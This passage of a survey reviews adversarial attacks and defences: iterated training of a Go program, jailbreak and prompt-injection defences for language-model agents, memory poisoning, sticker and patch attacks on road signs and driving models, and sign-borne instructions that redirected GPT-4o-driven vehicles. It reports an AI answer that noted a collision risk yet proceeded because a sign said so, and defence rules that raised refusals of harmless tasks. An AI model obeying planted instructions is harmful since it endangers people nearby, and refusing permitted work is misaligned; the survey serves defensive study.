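There is some evidence that repairs make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing power to gain each percentage point of win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the final program from the nine rounds, without using its earlier versions. The attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096, and their training then stalled. The project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*, describes the program as easily attacked until it uses a lot of search. Even 512 visits is far more than KataGo needs to outplay people, and the defender has to run the extra search on every move.

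An attacker's failure to make progress is weak evidence of security. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visits. The ninth attacker also won often at 65,536 visits against the same program that stopped the other two at 4,096. The experiments show that attacks came to require more compute, but a determined attacker could still carry them out.

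Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and repairing the program took 282, about an eighteenth as much. This difference favours the defender less than it seems to, because a defender who wants to repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them has to find attacks as well as block them, and has to find many, while a real attacker needs only one.

Nine rounds may be too few. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks could fully protect a Go program, if researchers find more efficient ways to produce them. They also suggest letting the program update while the attacker is still learning, much like Goodfellow's proposal to stop deploying fixed models.

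### Training language models against a learning attacker

Researchers have used similar methods on language models, where variety among the attacks also matters. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside several defender models. Defenders that faced this learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those that faced fixed attackers. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did better against that defender than against others, and was more likely to settle on a single strategy. Training against several defenders at once made the attacks more diverse.

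*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tests a model trained in this way against three established adaptive jailbreak methods and the attacker model from its own training. These attacks succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model, but only 7% to 25% of the time after training. A gradient-based method had the highest remaining success rate, 25%, while the two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time.

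The three established attack methods were not used in training, so the result suggests that the repair partly carried over to other attacks, though it did not block the whole class. The remaining attack success rates may also be underestimates, since Nasr and colleagues' work on twelve published defences showed that attacks fitted to a defence can achieve much more.

### Agents that learn from attacks during use

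*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent defence that learns without changing the model's parameters. After each task, a language model judge reads the record of the agent's actions. If it finds a harmful action, another step turns the failure into a written rule that states when the rule applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. The system groups related rules under more general ones. Before the next task, it retrieves the few most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.

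Against fixed attacks on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the defence cut the success rate of AgentDojo's injected instructions from 49.0% to 0.42%. The best of four other defences cut it to 3.7%. The example injections Le and colleagues print use nearly the same wording around different demands, so one good rule could stop many of them. The result therefore mainly shows that the defence blocks known attacks quickly.

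They also ran two adaptive jailbreak programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Both rewrite their prompts in response to the agent's answers, within a fixed number of queries. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Agent's model | Attack | No defence | Best of the four other defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
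| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Le and colleagues emphasise the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where their defence cut the attack success rate to less than a quarter of the best alternative's. The advantage was only two to three percentage points on Kimi K3, which was harder to attack to begin with. Defences that learn during use may therefore help most when the underlying model is easy to attack.

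The defence also made attacks slower. In one sequence of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without the defence, after a median of three rounds of rewriting. With the defence, it succeeded on ten, after a median of 11.5 rounds. Even so, 11.5 rounds is not many for an automated attacker that loses nothing by failing. Because the number of queries was limited, the experiment also doesn't show how many of the other 90 requests would have succeeded with more.

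### How far the learned rules carry over

To test whether the rules help with new attacks, Le and colleagues stopped the system from learning after the first 100 requests while X-Teaming continued with other requests. With GLM-5.2 as the agent's model, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests in the sequence with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% when the system kept learning. Most of the benefit came from rules written during the first 100 requests.

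General rules also worked better than stored examples. When the system only recalled earlier successful attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Turning those attacks into rules lowered the success rate to 28%, and grouping the rules under more general ones lowered it to 18%.

However, the new attacks in these tests were new requests from the same attack program, so the experiments don't show whether the learned rules would stop an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak. They also don't show whether rules learned from jailbreaks help against injected instructions, because the system started each benchmark with no rules. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may be weaker against attacks that differ substantially from earlier ones.

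*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) argues that a truly new attack matches none of a system's accumulated rules, and that stored examples of past attacks generalise weakly to variations. It proposes retraining the filter itself on failures found in real traffic, with a small amount of human confirmation. *COPA* (2026) retrains a model on one type of injected instruction after another, and addresses the risk that learning to resist a new attack weakens protection against old ones. The Go program in the nine-round experiment probably avoided this problem because its training data still included games from every earlier round.

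*CAITLYN* (2026) tests an agent defence on injected instructions that the defence's original rules did not cover. With those rules alone, 77% to 79.5% of the attacks succeeded across three agents. The defence then wrote new rules from its failures, tested them on harmless and hostile examples, and discarded any that were too broad. This lowered the attack success rate by about 40 percentage points, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded.

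All of these systems depend on detecting that an attack has succeeded. Le and colleagues use the same model as agent and judge, so an attack that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge, and then the system writes no rule. When a legitimate task included a step that looked harmful on its own, the judge sometimes turned that step into a rule that blocked similar legitimate tasks. In one test, rules learned from attacks raised the agent's refusal rate on harmless tasks from 0% to 5.1%.

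The memory is also a new target. Le and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers planted false experiences in an agent's memory and kept control of the agent across later sessions.

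## Attacks on physical objects, in the laboratory and on commercial cars

A Go program or a chatbot receives an attacker's move or text exactly as it was sent. An attacker who can only alter a physical object, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, has less control over the input, because the image that reaches the model also depends on the car's distance, the weather and the camera. Attacks that work on image files might therefore fail on the road. Researchers have tested this with printed signs, robots and commercial cars.

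### Why objects are harder to alter than image files

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties of attacking a real road sign rather than an image file. As a car approaches a sign, its camera's distance and angle to the sign keep changing. Light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the sign or the lens. An attack on an image file can alter any pixel, including the background, but someone altering a real sign can't control what stands behind it. Changes to a file can be too faint for people to notice, but on a real object a camera may not pick them up. Printers also reproduce some colours inaccurately.

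Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Outline of Deception* that physical alterations have to be larger than digital ones, which makes them easier for people to spot. Their method puts an adversarial pattern around the edge of a road sign and leaves the number or symbol visible. It fooled research classifiers up to 90% of the time.

### Optimising over viewing conditions

Attackers deal with varying conditions by designing for the whole range of them at once. A standard method is expectation over transformation, which Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. Let $t$ be a transformation that turns a printed design into something the camera might record, for example by shrinking, tilting or darkening it. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and looks for the altered image $\tilde x$ that does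 best on average:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(\tilde x)),\tilde y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(\tilde x),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon$$

The loss $L$ is small when model $f$ gives the answer $\tilde y$ that the attacker wants. The distance $d$ measures how much the altered image differs from the original $x$, and $\varepsilon$ limits that difference. In practice, a program estimates the average from a batch of random transformations, adjusts the design slightly and repeats.

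The result depends on how accurately the attacker guesses the conditions, $T$. Even when the average is good, the attack can fail completely at some distances, which matters a great deal for cars that store the signs they detect.

Eykholt and colleagues used a version of this for stickers. They worked from real photographs of a sign as well as artificial transformations, because artificial ones may miss some physical effects. With $\delta$ for the alteration, they minimised

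$$\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\big[J(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*)\big]$$

The last term is the loss averaged over images $x_i$ of the sign, where $y^*$ is the attacker's chosen answer. The mask $M$ confines the alteration to certain parts of the sign, and $T_i$ tilts and scales the alteration to match the sign in each image. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small alterations.

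### Stickers on stop signs

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues used this method to make two classifiers label a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. One classifier was trained on American road signs and the other on German road signs, with the stop signs replaced by American ones. They photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and tested every tenth frame.

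| Alteration | Classifier | Success in photographs | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Tests on unaltered signs gave little indication of this. The German classifier had recognised 99.4% of 181 ordinary photographs of stop signs that the researchers took, and the American one recognised the unaltered sign in every photograph and frame of the experiment.

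The conditions of this experiment favored the attacker, however. The researchers had white-box access to both classifiers, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it in the expected way. When they cropped the images partly at random, the abstract stickers made the American classifier output the chosen speed limit about 70% of the time and the German one about 60%, although both still misclassified the sign at least 90% of the time. The experiment also did not test the earlier step in which a car has to find the sign in the whole scene.

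Later classifiers have the same weakness, even when the attacker uses a different model to calculate the alteration. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested four types of classifier on German signs, using Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method and two attacks that imitate shadows and patches of light.

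| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | With stickers | With shadows | With light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 55.3% | 56.7% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.1% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% | 66.9% | 71.1% | 75.6% |

These figures are mixed evidence on whether a good score on ordinary images can replace a security test. The four classifiers rank in the same order with stickers as on ordinary images, but with light, the second-best classifier on ordinary images does worst. The size of the drop is also hard to predict from the ordinary score. Swin-T, for example, misreads about one ordinary image in 200 but one stickered image in three.

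MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose a defence that teaches a classifier to associate each sign with a written description. The defence improved accuracy in every column of the table, by two to five points for stickers and up to 12.5 for shadows. They tested it only against static attacks.

### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems are built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe the scene, explain what is happening and recommend an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three open systems of this kind, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a driving simulator. They placed a calculated pattern on a bus shelter's advertising panel near a crossing with a pedestrian in the road, and another on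 a billboard beside a highway with a concrete barrier on the right. They searched for each pattern using only a model's answers, about 6,000 in total.

With the patterns, the three systems recommended accelerating at the crossing or turning towards the barrier in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without them, the systems made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3%. The patterns also changed the systems' descriptions of the scene. Based on a keyword check, Dolphins' output mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the pattern and 21% with it. LeapVAD's output still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames with the pattern but recommended accelerating in 68%, so it did both in at least 16% of frames.

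*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) then tested patterns made for one of these systems on the other two, where they kept 73% to 91% of their effect. An attacker would therefore not need to know which of the three systems a car was using.

Both studies took place entirely in simulation, and nobody printed the patterns or filmed them with a real camera. The first study allowed for small shifts in position and brightness changes of up to 10%, which is a narrow range compared with conditions on a real road. Fernandez and colleagues say physical tests still need to be done. The high transfer rates may also reflect how much the three systems have in common. Dolphins and LeapVAD process images with components from the same family, and patterns transferred especially well between those two.

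### Signs that give instructions

The patterns on the bus shelter and the billboard mean nothing to a person, but they exploit flaws in how a model turns pixels into objects. If the vehicle uses a vision-language model, an attacker can also put up a sign with instructions for the vehicle in ordinary words. The model may read the sign correctly and still make a dangerous mistake, because it treats a stranger's text as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, using a sign instead of a web page or an email.

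Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs in *CHAI*, short for command hijacking against embodied AI. Their attacker knows the vehicle's task and the model's standing instructions and can query the model, but has no access to its internals. A second language model generates short phrases, and a program then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most images of a scene. This applies the averaging idea to a sign's wording as well as its appearance.

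Three tasks used simulated or recorded images: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a drone searching for a police car, and a car deciding what to do at a crossing. A fourth used printed signs and a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its way, so the right decision was to stop. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, it covers only images that the search had not used.

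| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone searching for a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decision | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

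The drone results come from simulation. In one set of flights, the drone chose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the other in 92% of runs when a sign there described that roof as safe. The robotic vehicle was real, and the signs worked on it despite changes in light and position. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

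Wording mattered more than appearance in most of these tests. In the drone search with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase never worked, even in the best colours. A well-chosen phrase worked 87% of the time in plain colours and 92% in the best ones. Appearance made a bigger difference in the landing task, where better colours raised the success rate of a well-chosen phrase from 26% to 73%.

A readable sign has some advantages for an attacker. People design lettering to be legible at a distance and in poor light, so printing and filming the sign weaken the attack less. Better perception doesn't protect a model and may make it more vulnerable. GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL, a small open model, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. The disadvantage is that people can read the sign too, although the attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of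 Spanish and English.

Ignoring all text would stop the attack, but vehicles need to read some signs, including those held up by road workers. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. The size of the effect in their experiment is somewhat uncertain because the comparison runs had no sign at all, rather than a sign with harmless text. Both models tested have since been superseded.

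### A commercial car in 2019

An attacker can see a research model's output for every image, which makes the model a better target in that respect than a commercial car. The car's sign-recognition system shows only its final decision, and the manufacturer doesn't publish the model.

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car electronics company Harman, worked around this by developing their attack on other models. They altered speed limit signs to make the car detect a different limit. They showed about 1,500 candidate designs on a television, photographed them from various distances and angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier that had not been used to make the designs. About 100 designs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it identified the original sign correctly. The researchers picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and set them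 up on a test track in Israel's Negev desert.

Around 40% of the printed designs fooled the car as it drove past at 30 to 70 km/h, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The 40% rate is high for an attacker who knew nothing about the model running in the car, but it applies only to designs that had passed the screening. The rate for all 1,500 candidates could be much lower.

The figure also depends on how the researchers classified the car's reactions. Sometimes the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they counted as a successful attack. When the car ignored a sign, they counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. In a test of whether an attacker can hide a sign, ignoring it would count as a success.

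### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested more cars and got a much lower success rate. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, from leading brands in the United States. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one did both), so there were five functions to attack.

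The attacks used stickers to hide a sign from the car. Wang and colleagues chose the three published methods that had already hidden physical signs from models the attacker had no access to, including RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues. They made stickers with each method on two stand-in models, giving six designs for each function and 30 combinations in all. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when its driver needed to know about it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign.

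They drove each combination three times, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars displayed every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three.

| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
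| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The published results also poorly predicted which method would do best. FTE had the highest published success rate and had reportedly fooled a commercial car, but it failed every time in these tests. RP2 had the lowest published rate, yet one of its designs hid a stop sign from one of the cars on every run.

Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the difference. None of the three methods had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the models the methods were designed for, two copies performed about as well as the originals and the third did better. But the two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted the share of video frames in which the attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car missed the sign altogether.

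The 6.67% success rate also depends on what one counts. Two of the six designs worked, both against the same car's stop sign recognition. At least one design therefore worked against one in five functions and one in four cars. The 6.67% measures how often a random design works on a random car, but the higher figures better describe an attacker who can try several designs and keep the best.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate seems high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

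### How remembering signs changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for some of the failures. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. These cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it, however long that took.

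This makes hiding a sign harder, because a single correct detection during the approach is enough for the car to remember it. It makes a fake sign easier to plant, for the same reason. Suppose the car has $m$ chances to detect a sign, that the outcomes are independent, and that the attacker succeeds with probability $p_j$ on chance $j$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{sign stays hidden})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_j,\qquad \Pr(\text{fake sign appears})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

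Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a sign, and stickers on the sign suppress each detection with probability 0.9. The sign stays hidden only if all 20 detections fail, which has a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Now suppose the car detects a fake sign with a probability of only 0.1 each time. It has the same 12% chance of ignoring the fake sign on all 20 occasions, so it detects the sign at least once about 88% of the time. A test that averaged results over frames would score the first attack at 90% and the second at 10%, almost the reverse of their success rates over all 20 chances.

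The success rate of real attacks varies with distance, which makes the average even more misleading. With white-box access to a research model, RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, for an average of 56.8%. Wang and colleagues calculated that a car with a memory would miss the sign only 6.6% of the time. For SIB, they calculated a 45.1% chance of hiding a stop sign and an 87.6% chance of planting a fake one. They didn't test fake signs on the four cars, so the low success rate there covers only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder.

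But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six designs, and the car that failed to detect two of the stickered stop signs had it.

The slow speed of the test also favoured the cars. The speed limit on the roof was 5 mph, at which a car takes about 20 seconds to cover the last 45 metres before a sign. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, it gets about 20 chances, as in the example above. At 30 mph it gets three or four, and stickers that work with probability 0.9 each time would hide the sign about 70% of the time. The cars may need less than a second, which would give them more chances at any speed, but a faster car would still get fewer.

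The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next. In the simulated tests on vision-language models, the longest run of failures averaged six to eight frames out of about ten, whereas independent failures at the same overall rate would give about five. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every combination either worked on all three runs or failed on all three, which suggests that the design mattered much more than luck. If all 20 chances succeeded or failed together, the stickers in the example would hide the sign 90% of the time, rather than the 12% calculated above, and the fake sign would appear 10% of the time, rather than 88%. The true values probably lie in between.

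### An attacker with a car to practise on

Wang and colleagues used only transfer attacks on the four cars and didn't change the stickers after seeing how the cars reacted. They describe this as the most realistic threat model for a product whose workings are secret, and earlier researchers had used the same approach to support their claims about commercial cars. But an attacker can buy or rent a car, as Wang and colleagues did, and keep experimenting.

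The low success rate doesn't set an upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve. Six failed designs are weak evidence even about attackers who don't adapt. If the designs were independent samples of what these methods produce, six failures would rule out only success rates above 39% per design, at 95% confidence. An adaptive attacker would also learn from each trial. Fixed attacks on language-model agents looked similarly weak until researchers tailored them to the defence.

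Testing attacks on a real car is slow, which gives some protection. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for 42 runs, or about three minutes each. At that speed, trying 100 designs once would take around five hours, and a search that needed 6,000 queries, like the one in the driving simulator, would take about 300 hours. Each run also gives the attacker little information, because the car either displays the sign or doesn't. A sensible attacker would probably develop designs mostly on other models and test only the best ones on the car, as Morgulis and colleagues did. The evidence doesn't show how far this would raise the success rate on current cars. The 2019 test used one older car and a different kind of attack, so the drop from its 40% success rate to the later 6.67% doesn't show that cars have become more secure.

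### The knocked-over sign

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues raised the more basic objection that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply knock it over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. Designing subtle stickers takes expertise, and the stickers may not work on the car in question, while knocking the sign over hides it from every car, in any light and from any angle.

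Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a safe car has to cope with missing or misread signs even when nobody attacks it. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the signs they should have, recognition systems make ordinary mistakes, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that handles these situations safely should also be safe at a stickered stop sign, whether or not its classifier can read it. They therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny alterations but does worse on ordinary signs.

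This is a strong argument against treating stickers on stop signs as a major new danger, and a reason to test the whole car rather than its classifier alone. It is weaker when an attack fools the car but not people. Drivers and road crews notice a missing sign, and someone will put it back up. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like ordinary graffiti, which people tend to ignore, so the sign could mislead cars for much longer while human drivers obeyed it as usual.

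The objection also applies mainly to hiding signs. A car can still detect a junction that would normally have a stop sign and slow down, but braking for every sign that might be false would be dangerous on a highway. There is also no crude equivalent of the advertising panel that made driving models overlook a pedestrian. A car has no safe procedure for a person it hasn't detected, unless another sensor or a separate system detects them.

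## What attackers have done to deployed systems

Researchers acted as the attackers in nearly all of these experiments, including the tests on commercial cars. Criminals have different goals and budgets. They rarely publish their methods, so evidence about them comes from incident databases, company logs and searches of the public web.

An attack can succeed against an AI system without being adapted to it. A filter can miss a malicious input that nobody designed to evade it, and an attacker who knows nothing about a particular filter can use a trick that works on many.

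### A phishing detector's uncertain cases

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched a search for "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues state that they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples, a term they use mainly for inputs that an attacker calculates, for instance by following a model's gradient. The keyword searches were a weak test because they would miss any report that described such an attack in other words.

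They then examined the logs of a cybersecurity company's phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate well-known websites to steal passwords or card details. The detector combines several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare the page with the real one and look for login forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

The study covered July 2022 and the 40 web domains that phishers targeted most. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. They discarded the other 4,500, which differed from the training data because of ordinary drift, such as a company's new logo or Netflix's changing backgrounds.

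The review found a possible deliberate trick on only about one page in 46. Later papers by some of the same researchers refer to more than 9,000 "evasions" in one month, but that figure counts every uncertain page.

The table shows the tricks on the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
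| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used blurring, cropping and similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text on a page. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone used gradient calculations to make any of the 100 pages, but acknowledge they can't prove this without asking the attackers.

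The pages are fairly good evidence that phishers try to evade detectors, but they don't show that phishers adapted to this one. To see how it classified a page, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. An attacker can blur a logo without doing any of this, because blurring works against text-reading software in general. The intention to evade is also inferred from screenshots, and a careless criminal might produce a blurred logo by accident.

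The sample also leaves out the most successful evasions. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type, in which a high score means phishing, a low score means harmless, and only pages with intermediate scores go to an analyst. A page that fools the detector completely gets a low score, so no analyst sees it. The 9,174 pages in the sample all had intermediate scores.

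A phishing page also has to fool a person, which limits how much an attacker can change. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran two studies with 470 people in total. Participants recognised evasive pages from the July 2022 collection more often than ordinary phishing pages, so the tricks seem to reduce the number of people fooled. But the researchers had told everyone to look for phishing. In Draganovic and colleagues' study, 126 people judged evasive pages without that warning, and the best-made pages deceived almost all of them, including IT experts.

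### Why attackers choose cheap methods

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the lack of calculated attacks to the resources such attacks require. Any attacker with enough resources can succeed, so a defence works by increasing the resources needed, and attackers use the method that achieves their goal with the least time, effort and money.

Their argument can be written as an inequality. Suppose a simple trick gets a share $q_s$ of an attacker's pages past the detector at a cost of $c_s$ per page, a calculated attack gets $q_c$ past it at a cost of $c_c$, and each page that gets through is worth $v$. The attacker gains from switching to the calculated attack only if

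$$(q_c-q_s)\,v > c_c-c_s$$

If blurred logos already get half of the pages through, even a calculated attack that always works can only double the number that succeed. Putting up twice as many pages may be cheaper.

In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that calculating an attack is easy and that the hard part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark. Defenders who find a feature that all of a tool's outputs share can block everything it makes. Berlin also asked why his company should give priority to calculated attacks when many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

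Attacks also take human time, although researchers usually count only queries to the model. In a 2021 phishing-evasion contest, the winning team of two needed 320 queries and finished on day 42, while a contestant working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate how long they worked, but their attack would look like the easier one if only queries were counted.

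Academic researchers have mostly studied other problems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where criminals have an obvious reason to evade a model. According to their slides, only three papers gave any cost in dollars.

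This argument convincingly explains attackers' behaviour, but it gives little reason to think the systems are secure. Calculated attacks are unnecessary partly because simple ones still work. If a company fixes its detector so that blurred logos no longer get through, $q_s$ falls and the calculated attack becomes more attractive. Calculated attacks can also come to take less effort, and language models that write code have probably made the tools for them easier to build since 2022.

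### Facebook's four layers

A company can make attacks more difficult without making any one classifier harder to fool. For example, Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe four layers of defence that a spammer on Facebook has to get past.

The automation layer looks for signs that a program is using the site, which stops attackers from sending many test posts quickly. The access layer checks whether an account obtained its permission to post legitimately, because most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The activity layer checks behaviour such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other people's accounts. Only the last layer, application, examines the content for things like nudity or hate speech. It contains the deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack.

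A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught them. The layers also share information about accounts, so a slightly suspicious account may be allowed to post less often. Facebook may then ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. The same post can produce different responses at different times. An attacker therefore gets fewer tries and learns less from each one than in an experiment where the model returns a score every time.

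Testing the content classifier alone, with or without an attacker, therefore doesn't measure how hard the whole system is to beat. A classifier that is easy to fool in a laboratory may be adequate as the last of four layers. But having several layers doesn't guarantee security, since simple tricks confused the phishing detector even though it also had several components.

Facebook (2015) described using the same economic reasoning against spam. Jonathan Gross, an engineering manager, said that attackers abandon campaigns that don't pay. The company therefore made developer accounts scarce, required more verification and tried to detect spam before it earned much. *Facebook Immune System*, an older paper from the company by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the company's attackers as well funded, with full-time skilled workers and global networks of hijacked computers.

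Facebook's staff were well placed to see attackers change tactics, and their accounts make it plausible that attackers adapted to the company's defences. However, these accounts come from the defender and include no counts of how often attackers changed tactics after a repair or how often the new tactics worked.

### Cases in the ATLAS catalogue

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviews four cases from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the research organisation MITRE. Criminals carried out only one of the four attacks.

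In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs of other people and a face-animation app to make lifelike videos. They fed these into a face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed its camera, then used the false identities to set up a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. They had clearly adapted the attack to how the system received images and checked that a face was alive. Eykholt and colleagues call the attack closer to brute force, since the face-recognition system appears to have allowed unlimited attempts without penalty. The case does not show the owners repairing the system and the fraudsters responding.

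Security researchers were behind the other three cases:

- At Proofpoint, an email security company, researchers noticed that the spam filter's scores appeared in the headers of scanned emails. They collected these scores, trained a stand-in model on them and used it to design emails that evaded the real filter.
- Staff at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector in a similar way.
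- Researchers found private code and passwords of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to prepare an evasion, but the case is about a leak and not an evasion.

The attacks on Proofpoint and Kaspersky were adaptive, because the researchers built them from each product's responses. They prove that someone could attack a commercial product this way, but they don't prove that criminals had done so.

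Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers who publish attacks often ignore the work of learning about the target. In one attack from a 2023 paper, a hospital employee improperly views a patient's records and makes other requests to hide this from a monitoring model. The employee needs full access to the model and knowledge of other people's requests. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the employee knows of about 25,000 of the week's 82,500 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 that week. The attacker would practically need to work in the hospital's IT department, where they could bypass the monitor altogether.

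### A 13-byte change to malware in Gmail

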